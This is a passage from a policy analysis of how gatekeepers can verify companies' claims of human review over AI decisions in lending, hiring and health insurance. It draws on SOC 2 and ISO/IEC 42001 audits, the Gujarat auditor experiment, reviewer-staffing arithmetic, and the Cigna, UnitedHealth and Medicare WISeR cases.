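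Penalties for the false promise itself are hard to find, but they may come first in health insurance. Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* reports that states have passed laws requiring human oversight when AI contributes to an insurer's refusal of care, and cites a California law from 2024. Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the new state laws on AI in healthcare give regulators a way to enforce beyond the general consumer protection rules. This should help, because where the law requires a review, a regulator only has to show that the review did not happen, not that the insurer deceived anyone.

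The EU's AI Act punishes some false answers directly. A company can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover if it gives an incorrect or misleading reply when an authority, or an official body that certifies products, asks it for information. The maximum fine for failing to assign competent reviewers is higher, at €15 million or 3%. The Act's fine for false answers does not cover answers given to anyone else, so an AI provider or insurer that gets a false answer from the lender has to rely on its contract or on the general law of fraud.

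### When a false claim pays

A lender that cares only about money will compare what it saves by lying with what it expects to lose. Lying does not pay if

chance of detection × penalty > saving

Suppose the fictional lender's four credit officers each cost $80,000 a year. If the lender claims that they review refusals but doesn't employ them, it saves $320,000 a year. With a 5% chance of detection each year, the penalty has to exceed $320,000 ÷ 0.05, or $6.4 million, to make lying unprofitable. On average, the lie would go undetected for about 20 years, and the lender would save $6.4 million in that time.

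| Yearly chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh a saving of $320,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than $32 million |
| 5% | More than $6.4 million |
| 20% | More than $1.6 million |
| 50% | More than $640,000 |

A settlement of MORSECORP's size would not be enough if the chance of detection were 5%; the chance would have to be about 7%. In practice it may be far lower. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), the largest settlements before MORSECORP's were for $11 million, and MORSECORP's was the ninth under a Justice Department initiative against cybersecurity fraud that began in 2021. That is fewer than three a year. Nobody knows the real number of false claims, but if, for illustration, 500 contractors had been making them, each would have had about a 0.5% chance of a settlement in any year. The lender's penalty would then have to exceed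 $64 million.

The saving may also be larger than four salaries. If a proper review of a refusal takes half an hour, the lender would need 19 officers for its 300 refusals a day. By claiming that four are enough, it would save 15 salaries, or $1.2 million a year. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would then have to exceed $24 million.

Small companies are particularly hard to deter with fines. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A European lender with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 for failing to assign competent reviewers. If it saved €320,000 a year by not assigning them, the chance of detection would have to exceed 53% for the fine to deter it. A much higher fine might bankrupt it, and raising a fine from $6.4 million to $60 million would not further deter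 a company that can't pay the smaller amount.

Courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties that far exceed the actual loss, which further limits private gatekeepers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* contrasts American law, which ties such clauses to compensation, with English law, which allows a larger sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. The paper's author knows of no court that has yet recognised the upkeep of human skills behind an AI system as a legitimate interest. The lender's false claim might cost its AI provider almost nothing, so a clause demanding $6.4 million would probably fail in an American court.

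The provider can instead cut the lender off, without going to court if its terms allow. The lender's loss depends on its alternatives. If switching to a competitor's model would cost $500,000, the expected loss would exceed the lender's saving only if the chance of detection were above 64%.

Raising the chance of detection is usually easier than raising the penalty. Suppose a gatekeeper checks one in five deployers each year, chosen at random, and its checks expose four out of five false claims. The chance of detection is then 16%, and a penalty of just over $2 million is enough to deter a false claim. Rewards for insiders could raise the chance of detection further. MORSECORP's whistleblower received more than 18% of the settlement, and a provider could offer a smaller reward to a credit officer who reports that her team has no time to read files.

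The argument so far assumes that the company knows its answer is false. Many of the employers in the ICO's study were sincere, so they had no reason to consider a penalty. A penalty that covers careless answers as well as deliberate ones can still influence such companies, because it gives them a reason to check before they sign.

### The right to fix a violation first

Colorado's 60-day period for fixing violations weakens its penalties. If a deployer that fixes a violation in time pays nothing, the penalty in the calculation above is zero, and a higher chance of detection no longer deters violations. The lender could do without its officers for three years, save $960,000, and hire them back when the notice arrived. Waiting until the end of the 60 days would save it about another $53,000.

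The right to fix a violation still makes sense for honest mistakes. An employer that misunderstands a new rule usually wants to comply, but it may hide the problem instead of asking for help if it fears an immediate fine. The right also lets a regulator with few staff settle easy cases by letter.

A gatekeeper can make the right less profitable by counting the problem as fixed only if the lender carries out the reviews it skipped as well as rehiring its officers. At six minutes each, reviewing a year's 75,000 refusals would take 7,500 hours, almost a full year's work for four officers, so the lender would spend roughly what it had saved. A lender might still take the risk, since it would pay only if caught, but in that case the applicants would at least get their reviews.

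Knowing violations deserve harsher treatment. A lender that knows nobody reads the files could have fixed this at any time, and it learns nothing new from a regulator's notice. The False Claims Act deals with such violations better than a general right to cure does. It punishes only knowing violations, but these include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. The government can normally recover three times its losses. A court may reduce this to double if the company cooperates fully and reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it, before any legal action has begun and before it knows of an investigation.

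Those 30 days start when the company learns of the problem, whereas a cure period that starts with a regulator's notice lets the company wait until somebody catches it. Even if MORSECORP first learned from its consultant in July 2022 that its score was wrong, it had only until August to report the violation on these terms. The whistleblower sued five months after that deadline. The Act covers only claims on government money, so it could apply to a hospital that bills Medicare for scans but not to an ordinary private loan. A purchaser or provider could still use the same timing.

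Questionnaires are useful because they create evidence of what a company knew. If a named manager signs a statement that officers read every file, but receives a monthly report showing that they opened a third, she will find it hard to claim an honest mistake. A gatekeeper should therefore ask for the respondent's name and a list of the records they consulted.

### When companies police themselves

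Companies sometimes offer to police themselves through an industry code. The US chemical industry did this after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of its Responsible Care programme promised to follow codes on safety and the environment, but the programme initially had no outside checks and no explicit sanctions. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Members did not improve faster than non-members and seem to have improved more slowly.

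One explanation is that a code without checks attracts companies that need a better reputation. This could easily happen with a voluntary pledge of human review. A lender that had just made the news for wrongful refusals would gain much more from signing it than a lender with careful officers.

Self-policing can work under the right conditions. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that had committed to policing their own compliance with air pollution law. Sites were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because companies that commit under threat mainly want to avoid the sanctions. Sites with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

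*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that companies which voluntarily reported their own violations later improved. A company has something to lose by admitting a violation, so an admission is more credible than a statement that everything is fine. A gatekeeper might reasonably put more trust in a lender that reports that two officers skipped files in March than in one that has reported no problems for three years.

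Inspectors can measure chimney emissions far more easily than how carefully someone reads a file, so regular visits may do less for human review than they did for air pollution. A gatekeeper can still use these studies to decide whose answers to doubt first. A bank with a good record, whose supervisor regularly examines its loan files, has a reason to answer accurately. An employer that has never been inspected, and fills in the form because a newspaper has just exposed its hiring software, could give the same answers and deserve much less trust.

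## Reading a SOC 2 report or an AI management certificate

A deployer can supplement its own answers with a document from an outside auditor. This is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Either document is better evidence than a questionnaire because someone outside the company did the checking. But the auditor usually hasn't checked whether people review the AI's recommendations.

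### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, and only licensed accountants may sign them. A report opens with a description of the company's system. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, it also contains management's assertion that the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed, and the accountant's opinion on both points. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or detect a problem, such as closing an employee's account on the day they leave. Some reports also cover whether the controls worked, and list the accountant's tests and results.

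The audit firm Linford & Company explains that the company's management is responsible for the description. The accountant checks that it is fair, but the company chooses what it covers. That could be the whole business, one division, one function or one type of information, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria*. The accountant then examines the controls stated in the description, as shown in a table published by the US Department of Labor (2022). If the description leaves out human review, the accountant has no reason to test it.

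The AICPA groups its criteria into security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, only security is mandatory, and the company being examined chooses which others to add. Processing integrity sounds closest to what a gatekeeper wants to know about a scoring system. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) defines it as processing data completely, accurately, on time and with proper authorisation to meet the company's own objectives. Software that calculates a score exactly as designed could satisfy this even if the design leads to bad refusals.

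Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains that a Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months. A new company may have only a Type 1 report because it has no history to test. A gatekeeper should be less willing to accept a Type 1 report from a company that has run the same process for five years.

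The company may leave a subcontractor's controls out of the examination, and this exclusion can be easy to miss. In that case, the report names the subcontractor and lists what the company assumes the subcontractor does. However, Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) reports that if a third party does everything needed to meet a criterion, the company must still describe how it meets that criterion through the third party.

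The report also lists tasks that customers are responsible for, called "complementary user entity controls". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes guidance to help its customers carry out theirs. In giving an opinion, the accountant assumes that customers do these tasks but does not check whether they do.

A reader should also check the list of tests, because an accountant can give a clean opinion even when some tests failed, as long as the failures didn't prevent the company from meeting the criteria. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that SOC 2 produces a report and not a certificate. A badge on a website therefore contains almost none of the information that matters. Companies normally share the full report only with customers and prospective customers, often under a confidentiality agreement. A gatekeeper should insist on receiving the full report.

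### A clean report from the lender's vendor

Suppose the fictional lender buys its scoring software from a company that has a Type 2 report on security, with a clean opinion, for January to June 2026. The lender forwards the report to a gatekeeper as evidence that the lender's own use of AI is under control. The gatekeeper can find out what the report covers by following one loan application through the process.

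| Step | Who does it | Place in the vendor's report |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant uploads payslips and bank statements to the lender's website | Lender | Outside |
| A cloud company runs the servers that hold the data | Subcontractor | Excluded, with a list of assumed controls |
| The vendor's software stores the data and calculates a score | Vendor | Inside, but only for security |
| The lender decides which of its staff can log in to see the score | Lender | Left to the customer |
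| A credit officer reads the file and decides | Lender | Outside |
| The lender sends the letter | Lender | Outside |

The accountant might have picked 25 people who left the vendor and confirmed that the vendor closed their accounts promptly. That check is useful to applicants, because a former employee with an open account could read their bank statements. But the report covers the lender's four credit officers only as people who log in, so every test would have had the same result even if they had approved every recommendation unread from January to June.

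If the vendor adds processing integrity next year, the examination will extend to how the software handles data and calculates the score, but it still won't include the officers. A second report, from the cloud company, would cover something even further removed from the officers' work. A lender could therefore send a gatekeeper two clean reports, totalling several hundred pages, without any evidence that a person reviews the lender's refusals.

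By December, the period covered by the vendor's report has been over for more than five months. Companies often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. Management signs this letter, not the accountant, so for those months the gatekeeper is relying on self-attestation again.

### Bringing the credit officers into an audit

An accountant can test the officers' review if someone names it as a control. The vendor can't do this because the officers don't work for it, so the lender has to commission its own examination. SOC 2 is meant for companies that provide services to others, so it would suit a lender that processes applications for partner banks. A lender that only lends its own money could ask an accountant for a different kind of examination under the same professional standards.

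The control could be one of the promises in the lender's rewritten claim: before any refusal letter goes out, an officer opens the payslips and bank statements and records a reason that cites at least one of them. The accountant would get a list of refusals, draw a sample and check the log and the officer's note for each. The list should come from the system that sends the letters, because a list from the review log might omit refusals that nobody reviewed.

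The size of the sample determines what the accountant can detect. If officers skip a share *p* of the files and the accountant draws *n* files at random, the chance that the sample contains no skipped file is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of refusals that officers skip | Chance that 25 files reveal nothing | Chance that 60 files reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

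At the lender, 5% of refusals is 3,750 people a year, and a sample of 25 would have more than a one in four chance of missing the problem. A small sample will usually expose a review that has collapsed, but it can easily miss one that officers skip only when they are busy. A computer can search all 75,000 log entries about as easily as 25 for cases with no record of the officer opening the file. The accountant then needs a sample only for work that takes judgment, such as reading the notes.

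Even a perfect result on the accountant's test would not show that the refusals were right, because an officer who cites a payslip but misses its conflict with the score still passes. To check the refusals, someone who understands lending would have to decide the cases again, or the lender would have to plant errors and see whether officers catch them.

*AI Accuracy*, by the audit firm Sensiba, says that SOC reports were not designed to validate an AI system's accuracy or bias, or the oversight of models. It proposes "agreed-upon procedures" instead, in which an accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. Sensiba sells this service, so it has a reason to stress the limits of SOC reports.

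This seems a better choice than SOC 2 for a gatekeeper with a narrow question. The steps could be to take every refusal from a week in March that the gatekeeper picks, count those for which an officer opened a payslip, and report the median time between opening the file and deciding. The gatekeeper would get two numbers it can interpret without any knowledge of auditing. The gatekeeper should draft the steps itself, because the lender could leave out the awkward ones.

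### Whether the AICPA has issued AI criteria

By early December 2026 the AICPA had proposed AI additions to SOC 2 but had not adopted them. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that a draft published in October adds "points of focus" on AI, covering governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts, poisoned data, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated output, and the risks of automated decision-making. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier.

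The new point of focus on automated decision-making could encourage accountants to ask about human review, but it may not require anyone to have it. Points of focus are examples of what a company's controls might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that under the AICPA's existing guide, the controls don't have to address every one. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the underlying criterion. If the same approach applies to the new points, the lender's vendor could get a clean report in 2028 without any control on human review.

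The AICPA is also revising its separate rules for the system description. O'Bannon (2026) reported the proposal in November in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. The proposal may matter as much as the AI points, because a gatekeeper depends on the description to learn who is inside the boundary.

Companies can already include AI controls in a SOC 2 report. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* suggests risk assessments that cover AI-specific threats, logs of who used which data, and procedures for responding to a compromised model. These controls are sensible for a vendor, but a lender could have all of them and still have no officer who opens applicants' payslips.

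In a second project, the AICPA is working with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to develop a certification for AI systems and agents. The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still in a pilot phase, and the full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

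AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, involves testing how an agent behaves. To be certified, an agent is tested on thousands of adversarial scenarios, with new tests at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). This is much stronger evidence about an agent than a policy document, but a reader could easily think it proves more than it does. For example, the co-founder of Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accountants, listed human oversight among the features built into the company's agents and added, "That's what AIUC-1 certifies."

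Testing can show that such a feature works, but not that the accountants who buy the product use it. Similarly, tests of a certified loan agent might show that an attacker can't trick it into approving a fraudulent loan, but they would not involve the lender's officers.

The accounting firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its internal agents. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certificate is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risk. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reasonably argues that new certifications begin as claims and earn credibility through repeated scrutiny, and that AIUC-1 is at the start of this process.

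### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. The organisation has to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself, and correct what it finds. An outside certification body examines this management system and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

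A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion, whereas a certification scheme produces a certificate from an accredited body. Control Institute's *Assurance Engagement* explains this difference using an older ISO standard on information security. The certificate is often only a page or two long, so a gatekeeper who receives nothing else has no description of any tests to read.

Accreditation means that another body has checked the certifier's competence. In the United States, the accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025. Anyone can print a certificate without being accredited, so a gatekeeper should look up the certifier's accreditation before relying on its certificate.

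The standard has an advantage over SOC 2 here, because it is designed for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. The fictional hospital could obtain a certificate whose scope includes its radiologists, and its auditor would then look at how it manages the risk that radiologists follow a wrong flag. If the hospital had identified this risk, put the head of radiology in charge of it, trained the staff and discussed it at an annual meeting, it would deserve its certificate.

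The hospital's radiologists might still miss a third of the bleeds that the software fails to flag. The standard sets no minimum catch rate, so the hospital would not lose its certificate over this figure alone. If the hospital had measured the problem and ignored it, the auditor should object, because correcting known problems is part of the management system. If the hospital had never measured it, the outcome would depend on whether the auditor thought it should have.

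A working management system is useful despite that limit. A hospital that has to record errors, name someone to investigate them and report back within the year is probably more likely to discover that its radiologists defer to the software. The certificate supports the claim that the hospital would look for the problem, and the gatekeeper can ask the hospital what it found.

The scope deserves as much attention as the boundary of a SOC 2 report. A vendor's certificate for "the development of candidate-ranking software" does not cover the hiring managers at the fictional employer who use it. Even a certificate in the employer's own name might cover only its customer-service chatbot. Along with the certificate, a gatekeeper should request three internal documents:

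- the statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists the standard's controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the others
- the risk assessment for the specific high-risk use
- the latest internal audit, including the problems it found and what the organisation did about them

An organisation that really runs the management system will have all three on file. If it has none of them for its hiring software, the certificate probably covers something else.

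### The allegations against Delve

We have assumed so far that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer of the start-up Delve, accused the company of selling largely fictitious audits. Delve's software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations, and the company had promised to make the process much faster.

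The writer based the accusations on leaked reports. According to the post, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained near-identical text. The writer also alleged that Delve supplied evidence of meetings and tests that never happened, that it drafted the auditors' conclusions, and that the audit firms signed without examining much.

Delve denied this and called the post misleading. It said that it does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors reach the conclusions and sign the reports. According to Delve, customers could choose their own auditor or take one from its network. Delve also said that the evidence the writer called fabricated was a set of templates customers could use to document their own processes.

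In April the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it. The split shows that the accusations seriously damaged the company, but neither the split nor the similarity of the reports establishes that any particular report was false. Accountants use standard wording for their opinions, and companies that start from the same template will produce similar descriptions, so honest reports on two small software companies might share many pages.

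Identical wording in the auditor's opinion in two reports is not a sign of a problem, but the descriptions of each company's staff and systems should differ, and so should any problems the auditors found. To establish whether the auditors did their work, an investigator would need their working papers, including the samples they drew and the records they examined. The leaked reports could at most give the investigator a reason to ask for those papers.

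The case does suggest an inexpensive check. An AI provider or insurer that holds hundreds of reports, as some may, could run them through ordinary text-comparison software and call the auditor whenever the test results for two unrelated companies match word for word. A customer who receives only one report has nothing to compare it with.

Accountants were worried about this kind of work before the accusations appeared. In February, the AICPA's magazine published an article on promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports. According to the summary in Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*, accountants warned in the article that the push for high volumes could reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA's ethics committee also issued clearer rules on independence in such engagements, and these rules took effect on 15 June.

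American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which another accountant examines a selection of a firm's work. The AICPA has now directed reviewers to pay particular attention to SOC 2, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Sometimes a specialist also checks the reviewer's conclusions, and the magazine credits this extra check with improving the performance of both firms and reviewers. It is a good idea, but the company that wants a clean report still picks the firm that writes it.

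### An experiment on who picks the auditor

Professional rules address this conflict by requiring accountants to be independent "in both fact and appearance", in the words of a letter published by the California Privacy Protection Agency. For example, an accountant may not own shares in the company. But the company still chooses and pays the accountant, and decides whether to rehire them the next year. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness, because it requires an independent bias audit but lets the employer hire the auditor.

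The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to its pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the regulator's help.

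The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, while the rest continued as before. Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned to them at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent engineers visited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the readings without warning the auditor. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

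The researchers also had the engineers repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness, since careless readings should fall on both sides.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully at the plants whose owners had not hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

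Average emissions from the plants then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations and plants could no longer count on their auditors to hide them. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fee, the repeat checks or the bonus for accuracy. Gujarat was probably also an extreme case, because competition had pushed fees so low that some auditors could hardly have afforded to take real measurements. American accountants can lose their licences for signing a false report, so the effect on SOC 2 reports might be smaller. But an accountant who offers cheap, quick reports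 to start-ups faces much the same temptation, and the start-ups' customers rarely see how the accountant did the work.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the White House's agreement with AI companies, Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI audits, asks who audits the AI auditors. The Gujarat results suggest that auditors should be checked by at least one party that neither they nor the audited company chose.

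### Who should choose the lender's auditor

A gatekeeper could copy most of the Gujarat system. A regulator might keep a list of qualified firms, collect a fixed fee from each deployer and assign a firm at random. It would then have a second firm repeat a small share of the audits. Repeating an audit would be easier than in Gujarat, where the smoke from the first test was gone by the time the engineers arrived. The lender's logs, payslips and notes are still there, so the second firm can examine the same 60 refusals. Neither firm can observe how an officer read a file six months earlier.

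An AI provider or purchaser that can't set up a fund could get much of the benefit more simply. It could draw one firm at random from a list of five, agree on the fee and steps with that firm, and have the lender pay. The lender should have no say over whether the firm gets next year's work. The draw should also take account of expertise, since a firm that audits lenders may not know how to read a radiology log.

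An AI provider earns money from every lender it lets in, so it may want a lenient auditor almost as much as the lender does. An insurer that has to pay when applicants sue over wrongful refusals has more reason to want an accurate audit, at least for the refusals that are likely to lead to lawsuits. If the provider chooses the auditor, someone other than the provider should run the repeat checks.

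Cost is the main objection. If an audit of the review costs $15,000, it adds less than 5% to the $320,000 a year that the lender spends on four credit officers. The same fee might lead a credit union with two officers and a few refusals a day to give up the software. A gatekeeper could audit a few such small deployers at random each year and keep the yearly audits for deployers that refuse thousands of people.

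## Checking that reviewers have the time and authority to disagree

An audit costs thousands of dollars, but a gatekeeper can first test part of the lender's claim with simple arithmetic, using the number of reviewers, the hours they work and the number of cases they receive.

### The staffing calculation

minutes per case = reviewers × productive minutes per reviewer ÷ cases

Productive minutes are those left for reading files after breaks, meetings and phone calls. If each of the fictional lender's four credit officers has six productive hours a day, they have 1,440 minutes between them. That gives them 1.44 minutes per application if they review all 1,000, or 4.8 minutes if they review only the 300 recommended refusals.

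The gatekeeper then has to find out how long a proper review takes. It could do this without visiting the lender, by asking an experienced loan officer from elsewhere to work through ten of the lender's files and time each one. If the quickest review takes eight minutes, the lender would need seven officers for the refusals alone, so its claim about four is false.

The lender may dispute the six hours, but even a full eight-hour day leaves less than two minutes per application. The fictional employer's claim is even easier to test. At six hours a day, a hiring manager would need 56 working days to spend two minutes on each of 10,000 applicants, so an employer that filled its 100 jobs within a month cannot have relied on one manager to do that.

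Officers have less time for each refusal on busy days than the average suggests. If 500 refusals arrive on the Monday after a holiday, the officers have less than three minutes for each, so the gatekeeper should ask for the figure for the busiest day of the quarter as well as the average.

Like a comparison with payroll records, the calculation can refute a claim but can't confirm one. An average of 4.8 minutes could mean the officers approve half of the refusals in ten seconds each and spend more than nine minutes on each of the rest. Decision logs would reveal that pattern, although they can't show whether an officer is reading a file or has just left it open. ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, but sets no number of minutes. That is sensible, because a forty-page loan file takes much longer to review than a one-page form, but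 it leaves each gatekeeper to set its own minimum.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. Its PxDx system compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

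Even without the leaked timings, a regulator could have told that nobody was reading the files from the monthly count of refusals per doctor, which Cigna already recorded on the scorecards it sent its doctors. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over 40 working days of six productive hours each, that is about seven seconds per claim, even if the doctor had no other duties.

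Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, and that it had built the system to pay routine claims faster. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care, but they can still leave the patient with the bill. One man got a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that had confirmed his deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

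The former Cigna executive who developed the system defended it to ProPublica on different grounds, saying that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. An insurer could reasonably make that argument to a regulator and ask permission to refuse some claims automatically. But Cigna's letters carried a doctor's signature, which patients and regulators would naturally take to mean that a doctor had considered the case.

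Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The company called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

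Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the patients' direct claims for unpaid benefits. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the patients had no standing to complain that PxDx had refused their claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. People who challenge a review often face this difficulty, since a refusal letter need not identify the process that produced it.

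Two named plaintiffs remain in the California case. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they and Cigna report that the company has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Both sides proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the two plaintiffs can represent a larger class of patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. By August 2026, more than three years after ProPublica's article, the California court had not decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

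### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth cut off payment based on these estimates and overrode the judgment of the patients' own doctors. The suit covers Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people entitled to Medicare.

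UnitedHealth has said publicly that it uses the tool to inform families and carers about the help a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of the allegations. The estate of Gene Lokken, whose records show a broken leg and ankle in 2022, leads the case. The company admits that an affiliate insured him and that his plan did not cover the services he received after a refusal. It also notes that the court has not certified a class.

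In 2025 the judge ruled that Medicare law pre-empted several state-law claims but let those based on the plan documents continue, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The patients say these documents promised that clinicians would make decisions. UnitedHealth's statement about human review is therefore a contractual promise, and the dispute is over whether its staff kept it.

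This also determined what evidence UnitedHealth had to produce. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court allowed the patients to obtain policies, training materials, oversight records and documents on how staff used the tool in practice, but not the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines built into the tool. A gatekeeper could likewise let the lender keep its scoring formula secret but require it to hand over its officers' instructions, caseloads and performance targets, which are better evidence of whether the officers are free to disagree.

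The court has not yet ruled on what the clinicians did. The case was still at the expert evidence stage this autumn, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts.

### A promise of clinician review in Medicare

In January 2026, the US government started a Medicare programme that promises human review. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, doctors in six states now have to request approval for certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, or face a review before Medicare pays. Six private companies use AI to help handle the requests. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare,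 a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

Approvals don't need such a review. According to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group, the company responsible for Ohio told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request for the time being.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request, up to 20% according to EFF, as quoted by Courthouse News. The contractors that ordinarily review Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of reviewing them, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. Suppose a procedure would cost Medicare $2,000, the company's share is 20%, and a clinician's review costs $40. The company makes $360 if the clinician agrees with a refusal and loses $40 if the clinician approves the request.

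CMS is aware of this incentive. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company loses its payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, and it bears the cost of unlimited resubmissions but is paid only once per patient for a service. CMS also audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can expel a company from the programme. EFF found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, or at most $40 of the $400 in the example. Expulsion is a much greater threat, but CMS would first have to detect a pattern of bad refusals. Approving everything would not be neutral either, because doctors have a financial incentive to request procedures that Medicare pays them for.

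Results so far are more about delays than about the clinicians. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about problems such as backlogs and missing decision letters. The agency's letter to Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but the reason was that Virtix had missed the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months.

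Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in that time. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each, the reviews took more than 3,333 hours. A clinician with six productive hours a day has about 360 hours in three months, so the two companies needed at least nine clinicians working full time on refusals. CMS could compare that number with their payrolls in an afternoon.

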